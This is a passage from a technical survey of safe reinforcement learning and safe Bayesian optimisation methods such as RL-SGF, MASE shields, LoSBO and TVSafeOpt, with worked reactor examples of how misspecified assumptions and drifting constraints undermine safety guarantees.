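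Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on reinforcement learning policy search with many parameters and report that it was effective in "minimizing constraint violation", which is a weaker claim than avoiding violations altogether. To apply the theorem, a user would have to know M for a neural-network policy. The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes LB-SGD as a lightweight option for policy spaces where safe Bayesian optimisation becomes impractical.

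### Keeping every policy update safe

A guarantee that holds throughout training lets an engineer stop at any time and keep the current policy. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, design an algorithm for this purpose, called RL-SGF. Let V(θ) be the expected cost of the policy with parameters θ, minus its budget, so that the policy is safe if V(θ) ≤ 0. RL-SGF looks for the best new parameters y subject to

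α·h·V(θ) + ∇V(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where h is a step size and α sets the degree of caution. The second term predicts how the cost will change, and the third allows for curvature. If α·h is 0.1, the condition lets the slack fall by at most 10% per update. It plays the same role as the halving rule in LB-SGD, but without a barrier in the objective.

The argument requires 1/h to be larger than L, a bound on how fast the gradient of V can change. (The published lemma describes L as a bound on how fast V itself can change, which would not be enough.) Under this condition, if the values and gradients were known exactly, every update from a safe policy would produce another safe policy.

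In practice the learner estimates the cost and the gradient from N episodes, and the required N grows as the slack falls. Suppose the total cost of an episode lies within 10 of zero, α·h = 0.1 and δ = 1%. For a short step from a policy with a slack of 1, the condition on the estimated cost requires about 1,100 episodes. With a slack of 0.1, it requires about 114,000. A similar condition on the gradient requires a number of episodes that grows slightly faster than the number of policy parameters, so it will usually be the stricter condition for a neural network.

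Each update is then safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. To keep the total failure probability over 1,000 updates to 5% by the union bound, δ must be 0.0025%, which takes 2.3 times as many episodes per update as δ = 1%. If the condition on N fails, Mestres and colleagues suggest collecting more episodes and checking again. Each attempt adds a chance of error, so a strict guarantee would have to divide δ among the attempts as well.

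RL-SGF avoids a common weakness of primal-dual methods, a popular family of algorithms for constrained MDPs. These methods subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and raise the multiplier when the policy exceeds the cost limit. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy has to break the limit before the method corrects the multiplier. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues also works this way, which is acceptable because it trains on simulated data. RL-SGF calculates a suitable multiplier for each update, so it doesn't depend on a starting value. Mestres and colleagues tested it only on a navigation example.

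*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) accepts unsafe policies early in training. The method first calculates an improved policy that is closer to the safe set, then trains a neural network to imitate it. Repeating this moves the policy towards safety step by step instead of forcing it into the safe set at once. Mattick and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable early on, before the policy has learned where the limits are. They prove convergence to the safe set and report results as good as or better than those of highly tuned alternatives. But convergence does not limit how many times the system breaks a constraint along the way, so the method suits a simulator, or a system in which violations do little harm.

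Wachi and colleagues consider this division typical of the field. They say that practical deep-learning methods may perform well after training but usually don't guarantee safety during it, while theoretical methods that do guarantee it rely on strong assumptions or perform worse in complex environments.

### Tightening along a predicted path

A learner with a model of the system's movements can check a whole sequence of actions before it takes the first one. Each step of the plan needs its own margin, because an error in the first prediction carries over into the second. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most 0.05 per step and that existing errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. The margin then follows the rule

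next margin = 1.2 × current margin + 0.05.

Starting from zero, this gives 0.05, 0.11 and 0.182, so a limit of 1 becomes 0.95, 0.89 and 0.818. The following table continues the calculation and adds two variations:

| Step | Error 0.05, growth 1.2 | Error 0.025, growth 1.2 | Error 0.05, growth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.945 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.878 |
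| 5 | 0.628 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.588 | 0.792 |
| 9 | below 0 | 0.480 | 0.784 |

If the system has to stay between −1 and 1, the longest plan that can pass with the original model has eight steps, and halving the model error extends this only to twelve. Stopping errors from growing helps much more. If the plan includes corrections that pull the system back towards its predicted path, so that each error shrinks to 0.8 times its size at every step, the margin never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25, however long the plan. The corrections need some of the actuators' range, though, so the plan itself cannot use all of it.

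A predictive controller carries out only the first action of each plan, then measures the new state and plans again, so the margins start from 0.05 each time. To rule out dead ends, the last state of every plan should lie in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the next planning attempt fails, the system can follow the rest of the old plan into this region. This condition serves the same purpose as the return test in SafeMDP but doesn't need a finite list of states.

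With a learned model, the error of 0.05 is an estimate and usually depends on the state. A plan through well-explored states needs smaller margins than one through unfamiliar states, so the region in which the controller can operate grows with the data. The error bound must hold at every state the system might reach, not just on average over the training data, which is difficult to achieve with a neural network. Research on learned predictive controllers for safe exploration goes back at least to a 2018 conference paper cited in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025).

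### Shields

A shield is a filter between a policy and the system. It checks each action the policy proposes and blocks any it cannot certify as safe. The policy can then be trained by any method, because safety depends on the shield.

The MASE algorithm of Wachi and colleagues is a shield of this kind. It estimates the safety cost μ(s, a) of each action a in state s, together with an error bound Γ(s, a). If the current limit is b, the agent may choose only actions with

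μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ b.

A limit on the total cost of an episode can take the same form, with b as the remaining budget. If the budget is 3 and the agent has used 2.5, the next action may add at most 0.5.

This check looks at one action at a time, so the agent can still reach a state where no action passes. For these cases, MASE assumes an emergency stop that always works and returns the system to its starting state. The agent uses it as soon as it finds no certified action, before it breaks a limit. Each stop also adds a penalty of c/Γ to the action that led to it, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest error bound among the actions in the state where the agent stopped. With c = 1, an error bound of 0.01 gives a penalty of 100, while a bound of 0.5 gives a penalty of only 2, because the state may not have been dangerous at all. As the estimates improve, the algorithm recalculates the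 penalties for past stops.

Wachi and colleagues report that MASE did better than other leading methods on grid worlds and on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, without any violations even during training. How far these results carry over to real systems depends on whether the system can be stopped and retrieved. An operator can often shut down a warehouse robot and wheel it back to its dock, but nobody can retrieve a rover from the bottom of a crater on Mars, so the rover needs a return test. Wachi and colleagues accept that stops may be too expensive in hazardous places and leave learning a way back for future work.

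*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for robots whose friction, mass or other hidden properties differ between episodes. The method trains a set of basis functions in advance and represents the robot's current behaviour as a weighted sum of them. During an episode, a least-squares fit to recent movements updates the weights, so the model adapts without retraining. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and discards those that would bring the robot too close to danger.

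Conformal prediction sets the margin from the sizes of past prediction errors. With 99 past errors and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error then stays within the margin with probability at least 95%. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition is hard to meet when a robot changes its policy or moves onto ice. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as errors come in.

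Unlike SafeMDP or MASE, Kwon and colleagues' shield has a target for the long-run average cost, so it allows some violations. They show that the bound on the average cost depends on the model's prediction error. In their simulations, which included hidden properties outside the training range, the shield led to fewer violations than other methods and added little computing time.

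## When the confidence bounds are wrong

A guarantee such as "every trial is safe with probability 95%" holds only if the model behind the confidence bounds is right. The remaining 5% (δ) covers only unlucky noise, not a length-scale that is too long, a norm bound that is too low or a seed that was never safe. The chance of an unsafe run is at most δ plus the chance that some assumption fails, which the theorems give no way to estimate. An engineer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the length-scale is badly wrong gains almost nothing by lowering δ from 1% to 0.01%.

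### Rules of thumb for β

According to Stenger and colleagues, most practical applications set the confidence multiplier β to a constant such as 2 or 3 instead of taking it from a theorem. If the Bayesian assumption holds, β = 2 leaves a 2.3% chance that the true value lies beyond the bound on the dangerous side, at one point in one round. The β from the Bayesian formula, which covers 1,000 candidates over a whole run, reached 6.26 by round 100.

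In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether the whole function stayed within the bounds. On average, the function left the bounds in 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for an average of 27%, so the bounds must have held almost always for some functions and failed almost always for others.

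This probably happened because the readings covered only a quarter of the range that Fiedler and colleagues checked. Far from any reading, β = 2 allows only values between −2 and 2, while a function with norm 10 may go well beyond that. An engineer therefore has little reason to trust β = 2 on a new machine just because it worked on another.

Practitioners cannot find the right constant by trial and error either, because each failed attempt is itself unsafe. Stenger and colleagues conclude that fixed constants often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour.

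### A length-scale that is too long

Taking β from a theorem does not help if the kernel is wrong. In the earlier example with a single reading, using a length-scale of 10 instead of 1 extended the certified safe set about ten times as far. If the right value is 1, the reading contains almost no information about settings that far away, and the next trial may be well past the limit.

Much smaller errors can invalidate the theorem's guarantee. For example, a constraint might be a single squared exponential bump of height 2 and length-scale 1. Its norm is 2 if the model uses the correct length-scale, 2.1 if the model uses 1.2, and 3.8 if it uses 1.4. If the model's length-scale is √2 ≈ 1.414 or more, the norm is infinite because the bump is too narrow to belong to the model's function space, and no value of B makes the guarantee valid.

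Early data tend to favour too long a length-scale, which is the dangerous error, because the first readings all come from a small region around the safe seed, where most functions look nearly flat. Suppose the learner has readings of −2 at x = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with a noise variance of 0.01. These readings are about four times as likely under a length-scale of 10 as under a length-scale of 1. Software that picks the most likely value will therefore choose the longer one, although the true constraint may turn upwards just beyond 0.5.

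Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and co-authors that reported safety violations caused by misspecified hyperparameters (the model's adjustable values, such as the length-scale). Many experimenters fix these values before the run, most commonly with a short length-scale, so that early data can't stretch it. But Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose the values for a truly unknown function.

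Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with a length-scale four times too long, and some runs were unsafe. The rate is uncertain because they report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% (943 of 10,000) for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case. Both figures are far above the permitted 1%. A length-scale five times too short made the search less effective. When the length-scale was right, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a rougher Matérn kernel made little difference to performance.

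### The norm bound

The bound B on the RKHS norm is a term in β, so setting it too low makes every confidence interval too narrow. Data can prove that B is too low but never that it is high enough, because measurements determine only the smallest norm that a function passing through them can have. The true function may have a larger norm because of how it behaves where nobody has measured.

For example, a bump of height −2 at x = 0 has norm 2. Adding a bump of height 5 at x = 3 raises the norm to 5.4 and makes the settings around x = 3 unsafe. The value at x = 0 changes only from −2 to −1.94, a difference that noise of 0.1 would hide.

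Prior knowledge doesn't supply B either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. For many kernels, the norm measures a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but a plant engineer has no figure for this energy in a temperature curve.

The experiment measured the effect of a wrong B by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions whose true norm was 10. The first version in the table used β = 2. The others calculated β from a theorem with δ = 1% and the stated B. Performance is the value of the final choice, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the best possible value is 100%.

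| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |

The theorem's 1% limit on unsafe runs applies to each function separately, which matters because an engineer with one reactor has only one function. With B = 2.5, the average over the hundred functions is below 1%, but on the worst function more than one run in eight is unsafe.

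### Bounds too wide to leave the seed

The last two rows show why an engineer can't simply choose a very large B. Even with the correct value, 30% of runs never got beyond their safe seed, and with twice the correct value, 68% never did. A learner stuck this way breaks no limits, but it learns nothing useful because it can only repeat the seed.

The cause is the size of the margin β·s(x) at the seed. In their main comparison, Fiedler and colleagues used noise of at most 0.01 and runs of 20 trials. With their parameters, the margin is about 1.03 after one reading at the seed and still 0.23 after twenty. If the seed has less slack than 0.23, the algorithm cannot certify any neighbour even after twenty readings there, although each reading is accurate to 0.01. Nearly all of β comes from B rather than from the noise.

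Part of this caution was avoidable. The model's noise variance was set to 0.01, which implies a typical error of 0.1, ten times the largest error that could occur. A variance of 0.0001 would have cut the two margins to 0.14 and 0.03.

### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on two numbers that an engineer can interpret: a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies x′ after measuring a slack of y at x if

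y − E − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0.

This is the rule from the first reactor example, where it certified every setting within 2.5 units of the seed.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to decide which certified setting to measure next. A wrong kernel or a poorly chosen β can waste trials, but it cannot make them unsafe. If L and E are large enough and the seed is safe, every trial is safe, with no failure probability δ.

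They suggest making E twice the noise limit where false alarms are expensive. A setting with almost no slack is safe, but about half its readings may fall on the wrong side of the safety limit, and an operator might respond with an emergency stop. Doubling E gives every newly certified setting enough slack that its readings cannot cross the safety limit.

In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. The lack of unsafe runs is weak evidence, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the theorem already ruled out violations. They did not test an L that was too low. The better performance is more informative, although the inflated noise variance put SafeOpt at a disadvantage in the main comparison. They have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and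 they suspect that it sometimes does not.

A second version, LoS-GP-UCB, works without a grid. Its certified safe set is a collection of balls around measured settings, and ordinary optimisation software can search each ball. Experiments on standard test functions with two, six and ten settings compared it only with random search.

### Who knows the slope?

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) object that the Lipschitz constant is typically unknown too. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge whether the result is reliable.

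Suppose the engineer assumes a slope of at most 2 °C per unit in the reactor, but the real slope is 4 °C. From the seed at 84 °C, LoSBO may move 2.5 units, and the batch then peaks at 94 °C. Taking smaller steps may not reveal the wrong assumption in time. With measurement errors of up to 1 °C, readings taken d units apart contradict the assumed slope only if they differ by more than 2d + 2 °C. The true difference is 4d °C, but the errors can reduce the measured difference by up to 2 °C. A contradiction may appear at shorter distances, but it is certain only beyond 2 units, where the peak is already above 92 °C.

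Estimating L from data has the same weakness as estimating the norm, because the steepest slope seen so far is only a lower bound on L. Fiedler and colleagues add that the trials needed for the estimate would also have to be safe.

Even so, LoSBO requires a weaker assumption than SafeOpt. With a squared exponential kernel of length-scale l, a norm of at most B implies a slope of at most B/l. Assuming values for B and l therefore implies a slope limit L, but a slope limit does not imply a bound on the norm. A plant operator may also be able to estimate a slope limit directly, for example in degrees per unit of input.

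All these methods assume that the seed is safe. If it is not, for instance because it came from an inaccurate simulator, the first trial is unsafe, and no earlier reading could have revealed the mistake. The version of SafeOpt printed by Fiedler and colleagues starts by assuming that the seed's value is on the safe side of the limit. If readings clearly contradict this, the confidence interval becomes empty, and the algorithm has no instruction for that case. A careful engineer would add one that stops the run, since an empty interval means that the model is inconsistent with the data.

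### Noise outside the assumption

LoSBO is especially vulnerable to a rare large error. If a thermocouple drops out and reads a room temperature of 20 °C, the apparent slack is 70 °C. With E = 1 and L = 2, LoSBO uses that one reading to certify every setting within 34.5 units of the one tested, and it never withdraws the certification. A Gaussian process combines the bad reading with others nearby, which reduces the error's effect if there are enough of them.

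Repeated readings at the seed show how much the noise usually varies, but they will probably miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 readings has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100. The noise may also be larger at settings the learner has not tried yet.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with the assumption that a computer can draw samples from the noise distribution. In each round the computer draws artificial errors, called scenarios, and takes the largest as the bound on the real error. If the bound may fail with a probability of at most 10%, and the user wants 99.9% confidence in that figure over all rounds, the first round needs 71 scenarios and round 200 needs 171. The multiplier is B plus a term that grows with the sum of the squared bounds.

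This method allows for heavy-tailed noise and for noise that depends on the setting, but the user must know the noise distribution well enough to simulate it and must still know the norm. It also does not let errors cancel, so when the learner keeps measuring at one point, the margin there levels off at roughly the size of one noise bound instead of shrinking to zero.

The theorem's proof that a whole run is safe with the chosen probability has a gap. It assumes that all the noise bounds hold at once, but the 10% chance of failure applies to each round separately, which would allow about 20 failures in 200 rounds. An occasional failure may be harmless because β depends only on the sum of the squares, but the proof does not establish this.

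In a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, a standard method ran unsafe trials and the new one did not. But the standard method's noise parameter was 0.00001, while the typical error at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.11, more than 10,000 times larger, so the method might well have failed under normally distributed noise too. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

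### Estimating the norm or sampling whole functions

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data and give a statistical guarantee for the estimate. They use the estimate in the existing confidence bounds, prove that the resulting algorithm is safe, and report better performance and safety than the state of the art in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum. A predecessor, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimates the norm locally, so that the learner can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth.

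Readings alone give only a lower limit on the norm, so any upper estimate needs an assumption about how the function behaves where no readings were taken. According to the 2026 paper by Tokmak and colleagues, existing estimates of the norm or the Lipschitz constant are either heuristic or come with guarantees that average over a population of functions. With the latter, the failure probability again describes a population of imaginary reactors rather than the specific one in the plant.

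That paper accepts such an average and drops the norm. The user describes the unknown function as a weighted sum of chosen building blocks with random weights. The computer draws many such functions, subtracts simulated noise from the readings, and adjusts each function to fit the result. The lowest and highest values at every setting become the confidence bounds. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 functions, of which only 41 touched the edge of the resulting band. A refined procedure that counts the functions touching the edge afterwards used 674 for its final band and 1,877 in total. The building blocks can contain jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out.

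The guarantee holds only if the real function behaves like another draw from the user's distribution. This is a more flexible form of the Bayesian assumption. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

The experiment used a Furuta pendulum, which is attached to the end of a rotating arm and has to be balanced upright. Over 20 trials, the algorithm tuned two controller gains without exceeding the limits on either angle, and the pendulum swung much less by the end. The theorem guarantees safety only for each trial separately, with a probability of 90% in this experiment. If the trials were independent, all 20 would be safe with a probability of only 12%. One successful run doesn't show whether the assumed distribution was right or just cautious enough for this pendulum.

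### Adjusting caution after violations

A different approach accepts some violations and controls how often they occur. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on a 2024 method by Zhang and co-authors that changes β during the run. β increases with a running score, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls slightly after a safe one. A score of 0.5 gives β = 0.67, a score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96, and at a score of 1 the margin becomes infinite, which leaves only choices already known to be safe. The share of unsafe trials then stays at or below a target α, even if the kernel, length-scale or norm is wrong.

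The learner can detect that its model is wrong only by violating limits. After enough safe trials, the score and β both fall to zero, which leaves the learner no margin. The formula works only if the target allows more than one violation per run, so a run of 100 trials needs a target above 1%.

A level of 5% thus has very different meanings, even when all the assumptions hold:

| Method | What a level of 5% permits in 100 trials |
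|---|---|
| LoSBO | No unsafe trials, since the guarantee has no failure probability |
| SafeOpt with a valid β | Any unsafe trials in at most one run out of 20 |
| Bounds from sampled functions | About five unsafe trials per run on average |
| β adjusted after violations | Up to five unsafe trials in every run |

The methods with an estimated norm or scenario-based noise bounds aim for the same kind of promise as SafeOpt.

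Avery and colleagues apply the adjustable β to cases where safe means not much worse than an existing policy, such as the standard treatment for a disease. Giving a patient the new treatment doesn't show how the standard one would have worked, so they estimate an upper bound on that outcome from earlier data. The bound has a small probability of being wrong, which they subtract from the allowed violation rate. If that rate is 5% and one bound fails 1% of the time, about 4% remains for the learner's own violations, and with four such bounds only 1% remains.

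In tests on simulated chemical reactions and film ratings, the violation rate stayed below the target, and only a few of the suspected violations were real. If the estimates are imprecise or the permitted loss is very small, the method may keep returning to the standard treatment, just as a learner can get stuck at its seed. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. The rate does not measure severity, so in the reactor, a peak of 91 °C and a runaway reaction would each count as one violation.

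## When the true safe set shrinks over time

Even a correct model goes out of date when the system changes. In the reactor with the worn cooling pump, the peak temperature at one setting rose from 84 °C to 91 °C in a year. If it rose steadily, the setting became unsafe in the eleventh month, although the operator had changed nothing. A heavier load or warmer surroundings can make a setting unsafe within hours.

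SafeOpt would keep certifying this setting, because its certified safe set never shrinks. Recomputing the set from all the data in every round helps little. Suppose the learner has 100 readings that average 84 °C, with σ = 1 °C and β = 3, and every later batch at that setting peaks at 91 °C. If the model treats all N readings as measurements of one fixed value, its upper bound is their average plus 3/√N. This bound reaches the 90 °C limit only after 525 batches have exceeded it.

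An operator would notice the first such batch, but that batch is already a violation. The learner also gets no warning about certified settings that it hasn't tried recently. It therefore has to withdraw a setting once the evidence for it is too old, before any reading breaks the limit. The faster the system can change, the sooner that evidence becomes too old. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) calls guaranteeing safety in advance under arbitrary changes "an ill-posed problem". Every method below assumes some limit on how fast or how often the system changes.

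### A margin that never reaches zero

As an illustration, suppose that a limit moves by at most v per step and that the learner estimates the slack at a setting from the last n readings, one per step. The noise requires a margin of c/√n, as it would for a fixed limit. The oldest reading may also be out of date by up to v·n, so the total margin is

c/√n + v·n.

With σ = 0.1 and β = 3, as in the earlier linear example, c is 0.3. If v = 0.001, the margins are:

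| Readings in the window | Margin for noise | Margin for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 28 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 1.009 |

The best window is (c/2v)^(2/3), or about 28 readings. The margin cannot fall below about 0.085, however long the learner runs. To halve this minimum, the drift would have to be eight times slower, or the learner would have to take eight times as many readings per step.

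The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because most readings in the window are newer than the oldest one. If the learner averages them, the drift shifts the average by about half as much, and the floor falls to about 0.067. If the wear follows a known trend, the learner can fit the trend and correct for it, but then safety depends on the trend continuing.

The floor hurts performance about as much as permanently tightening every limit by 0.085. If the best safe choice lies on a limit, the learner loses a similar amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A drifting objective has a similar effect. According to *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026), regret generally cannot grow more slowly than T in that case, and the realistic aim is to bound the average regret in terms of the drift rate.

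A sliding window is easy to add to existing software. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) describes using one with Bayesian optimisation when the objective changes over time. For safety, the engineer also has to know v, because they cannot tell from the readings in the window how far the limit will move next.

### A model that forgets gradually

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) extends SafeOpt to limits that change over time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds time as an input to the Gaussian process, so two readings can become less correlated as the time between them grows. Suppose the earlier example has a single reading of −2 at the seed, and the correlation in time is squared exponential with a scale of ten steps. The reading then certifies the seed for five more steps.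 At the sixth, the upper bound rises above zero and the seed is no longer certified.

The engineer also supplies a cap, L(t), on how much any limit can change between step t and the next. In each round, TVSafeOpt does the following:

1. It widens the previous confidence interval at every setting by the cap, in both directions.
2. It keeps the part that overlaps with the new interval from the Gaussian process.
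3. It certifies a setting if, for every limit, some previously certified setting has enough certain slack to cover the distance between the two and a further L(t).

Suppose the cap is 1 °C per week and the lower bound on a setting's slack is 5 °C. Without useful new data, the lower bound falls to 1 °C after four weeks, which is just enough to keep the setting certified. After five weeks the algorithm withdraws the setting, even if no batch has come near 90 °C. Because of the extra L(t), every certified setting will still be safe one step later.

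With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting is safe at every step if the caps, the slope limit and the bound on the RKHS norm are correct. The seed needs a slack of at least L(0). The printed assumption requires only a positive slack, but the algorithm's starting bounds rely on the larger amount.

The theorem becomes less useful as the run gets longer. If the correlation in time has a fixed scale, readings far apart in time are nearly independent, so the maximum information gain γ can keep growing in proportion to the length of the run. TVSafeOpt uses Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier β, which grows with γ. In the earlier example with B = 2 and σ = 1, a run 100 times as long could raise γ from 10 to 1,000 and β from 7.3 to 47. B would probably have to increase too, since a function that keeps changing usually has a larger norm over a longer period.

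Li and colleagues prove near-optimality only for periods in which nothing changes. Even then, they compare the learner only with the best setting it could reach while keeping a slack of ε + L̄, where L̄ is at least the sum of all the caps over the run. With a cap of 0.001 and 200 steps, L̄ is at least 0.2, so the theorem gives no guarantee about settings within 0.2 of a limit, apart from the seed.

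In Li and colleagues' synthetic test, the true safe set is a disc of radius 1 that moves one unit away and back every 50 steps. By the printed formula, the seed is unsafe for 15 of every 50 steps. They plot the sets that each algorithm certified as safe at steps 30, 100 and 170. TVSafeOpt's sets lay inside the disc each time and excluded the seed when it was unsafe, while SafeOpt's contained many unsafe settings. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3% less regret.

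They then simulated three gas compressors running in parallel, aiming to minimise power use as operating conditions changed. Of the settings each method certified as safe, a much smaller share was actually unsafe for TVSafeOpt than for SafeOpt, but TVSafeOpt also covered less of the true safe set. Li and colleagues conclude that TVSafeOpt "ensures safety" in this case, which is a stronger claim than that it reduces violations. An unsafe setting in the certified set does no harm unless the learner tries it, but the theorem is supposed to rule out, with high probability, both certifying unsafe settings and trying them.

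### Starting again after a change

Holzapfel and her co-authors deal with changes that are abrupt but rare, such as a drone picking up a load. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), assumes that the system stays in each mode for a minimum time. It runs SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds, then keeps the certified controller with the best predicted score. Throughout, it compares each measured score with the model's prediction. If the two differ too much, ETSO discards all its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

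The trigger comes from *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022), which uses it to avoid having to know the rate of change. ETSO resets when

|measured score − predicted score| > √(2·ln(2π_t/δ))·(s + σ),

where s is the model's standard deviation at the tested controller, σ is the noise level and π_t divides the false-alarm probability δ over the rounds. With δ = 5% and π_t = π²t²/6, the square root is about 4.2 in the tenth round. Applied to reactor temperatures with σ = 0.5 °C, the threshold is about 15 °C at an uncertain setting with s = 3 °C. At a well-measured setting with s = 0.2 °C, it is about 3 °C.

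SafeOpt deliberately picks uncertain settings when exploring, so the trigger is least sensitive then. Holzapfel and colleagues point this out, and add that some changes are too small to need detecting. Gradual wear is harder to detect because each new reading pulls the prediction towards the current value, so a slow drift might never produce a prediction error large enough to set off the trigger. The assumption that the system stays in one mode between changes rules out such drift.

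ETSO's safety result depends on two assumptions:

- The backup controller and its neighbours are safe in every mode the system can enter.
- ETSO detects every change that matters, and the controller in use when the change occurs does not cause a failure in the new mode.

The second assumption covers the most dangerous moment, the first trial in the new mode. The trigger can react only after that trial, so no calculation protects the trial itself. Holzapfel and colleagues distinguish a minimum acceptable score from a lower, critical score at which the system fails. When a change occurs, the controller in use may score below the minimum, but they assume it stays above the critical score.

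Each restart also begins a new SafeOpt run with its own failure probability. At 1% per run, ten restarts could raise the total to 11%. After a reset, ETSO sets the new minimum score relative to the backup controller's performance. If the backup flies worse in strong wind, the learner therefore accepts worse flights from other controllers too.

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO in simulation and on a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter, with one flight per trial. They introduced artificial changes meant to resemble typical ones. SafeOpt failed after some changes, both during its search and after it had settled on a controller. ETSO stayed safe and achieved better control over time. This is good evidence that resetting helps after abrupt changes, but the experiments didn't test slow wear. The experimenters also chose the changes, so the results can't show how often a real change would cause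 a crash under the current controller before the first reset.

### Tightening the last observed limit

If the learner can see the whole constraint function after every round, it needs no confidence bounds. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* assumes this, and also that the constraint changes by at most v between rounds at every point. The learner then picks the next choice by solving yesterday's problem with a tightened limit:

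minimise f_{t−1}(x) subject to g_{t−1}(x) + v ≤ 0.

Every choice the learner makes satisfies g_t(x) ≤ g_{t−1}(x) + v ≤ 0, so every round is safe with certainty. This is geometric shrinkage with τ = v, applied to the most recent limit. The learner needs a safe first choice, and in every round some choice must have a slack of at least G. If v exceeds G, the tightened problem may have no solution. The listed assumptions don't rule this out, but the paper mainly covers long runs in which v is tiny.

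The paper measures regret against the best safe choice of each separate round. If every objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate, the regret is of order

√((V_f + V_g)·T),

where V_f is the total change in the objective over the run and V_g = v·T is the total allowed change in the constraint. With a fixed objective, this is T·√v. The average loss per round is then of order √v, so making the drift 100 times slower reduces the bound only tenfold.

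The mixing argument used for OSOCO gives a smaller bound. A mixture with weight 2v/G on the choice that has slack G, and the remaining weight on the best safe choice, satisfies the previous round's tightened limit. With a fixed objective, the loss per round is so at most 2v/G times the largest possible difference in the objective. If v = 0.001, G = 0.1 and the largest difference is 1, the bound is 0.02 per round. The published proof gives about 0.14 if its slope and curvature constants are also 1. The mixing argument requires 2v ≤ G but not strong convexity.

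Both bounds on the average loss go to zero only if v does. The theorem allows this by letting v depend on T, but a pump's rate of wear does not depend on the planned length of the run.

A second version does not solve a constrained problem after the first round. Instead, it minimises the objective plus a weight times the constraint function g, and adjusts the weight after each round. To stay safe, it must lower the weight in small steps and raise it in large ones. With slope and curvature constants of 1, a choice set of diameter 1 and G = 0.1, the step size is 1 for lowering the weight and 8,800 for raising it. Exceeding the tightened limit by 0.001 then raises the weight by 8.8, although the ideal weight is never above about 10. The regret bound is of the same order as for the first version, but the paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much this caution would worsen performance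 in practice.

### Change that is faster than assumed

If the limit moves by 0.003 per step instead of the assumed 0.001, a learner that observes the whole constraint every round can exceed the limit by at most 0.002 before the next observation corrects the error. A learner that relies on older readings can be much further off: with the 28-reading window, the margin could be too small by 28 × 0.002 = 0.056. With TVSafeOpt, a reactor setting with 5 °C of slack and an assumed maximum rise of 1 °C per week could remain certified through the fourth week. If the real rise is 2 °C per week, the setting becomes unsafe halfway through the third week.

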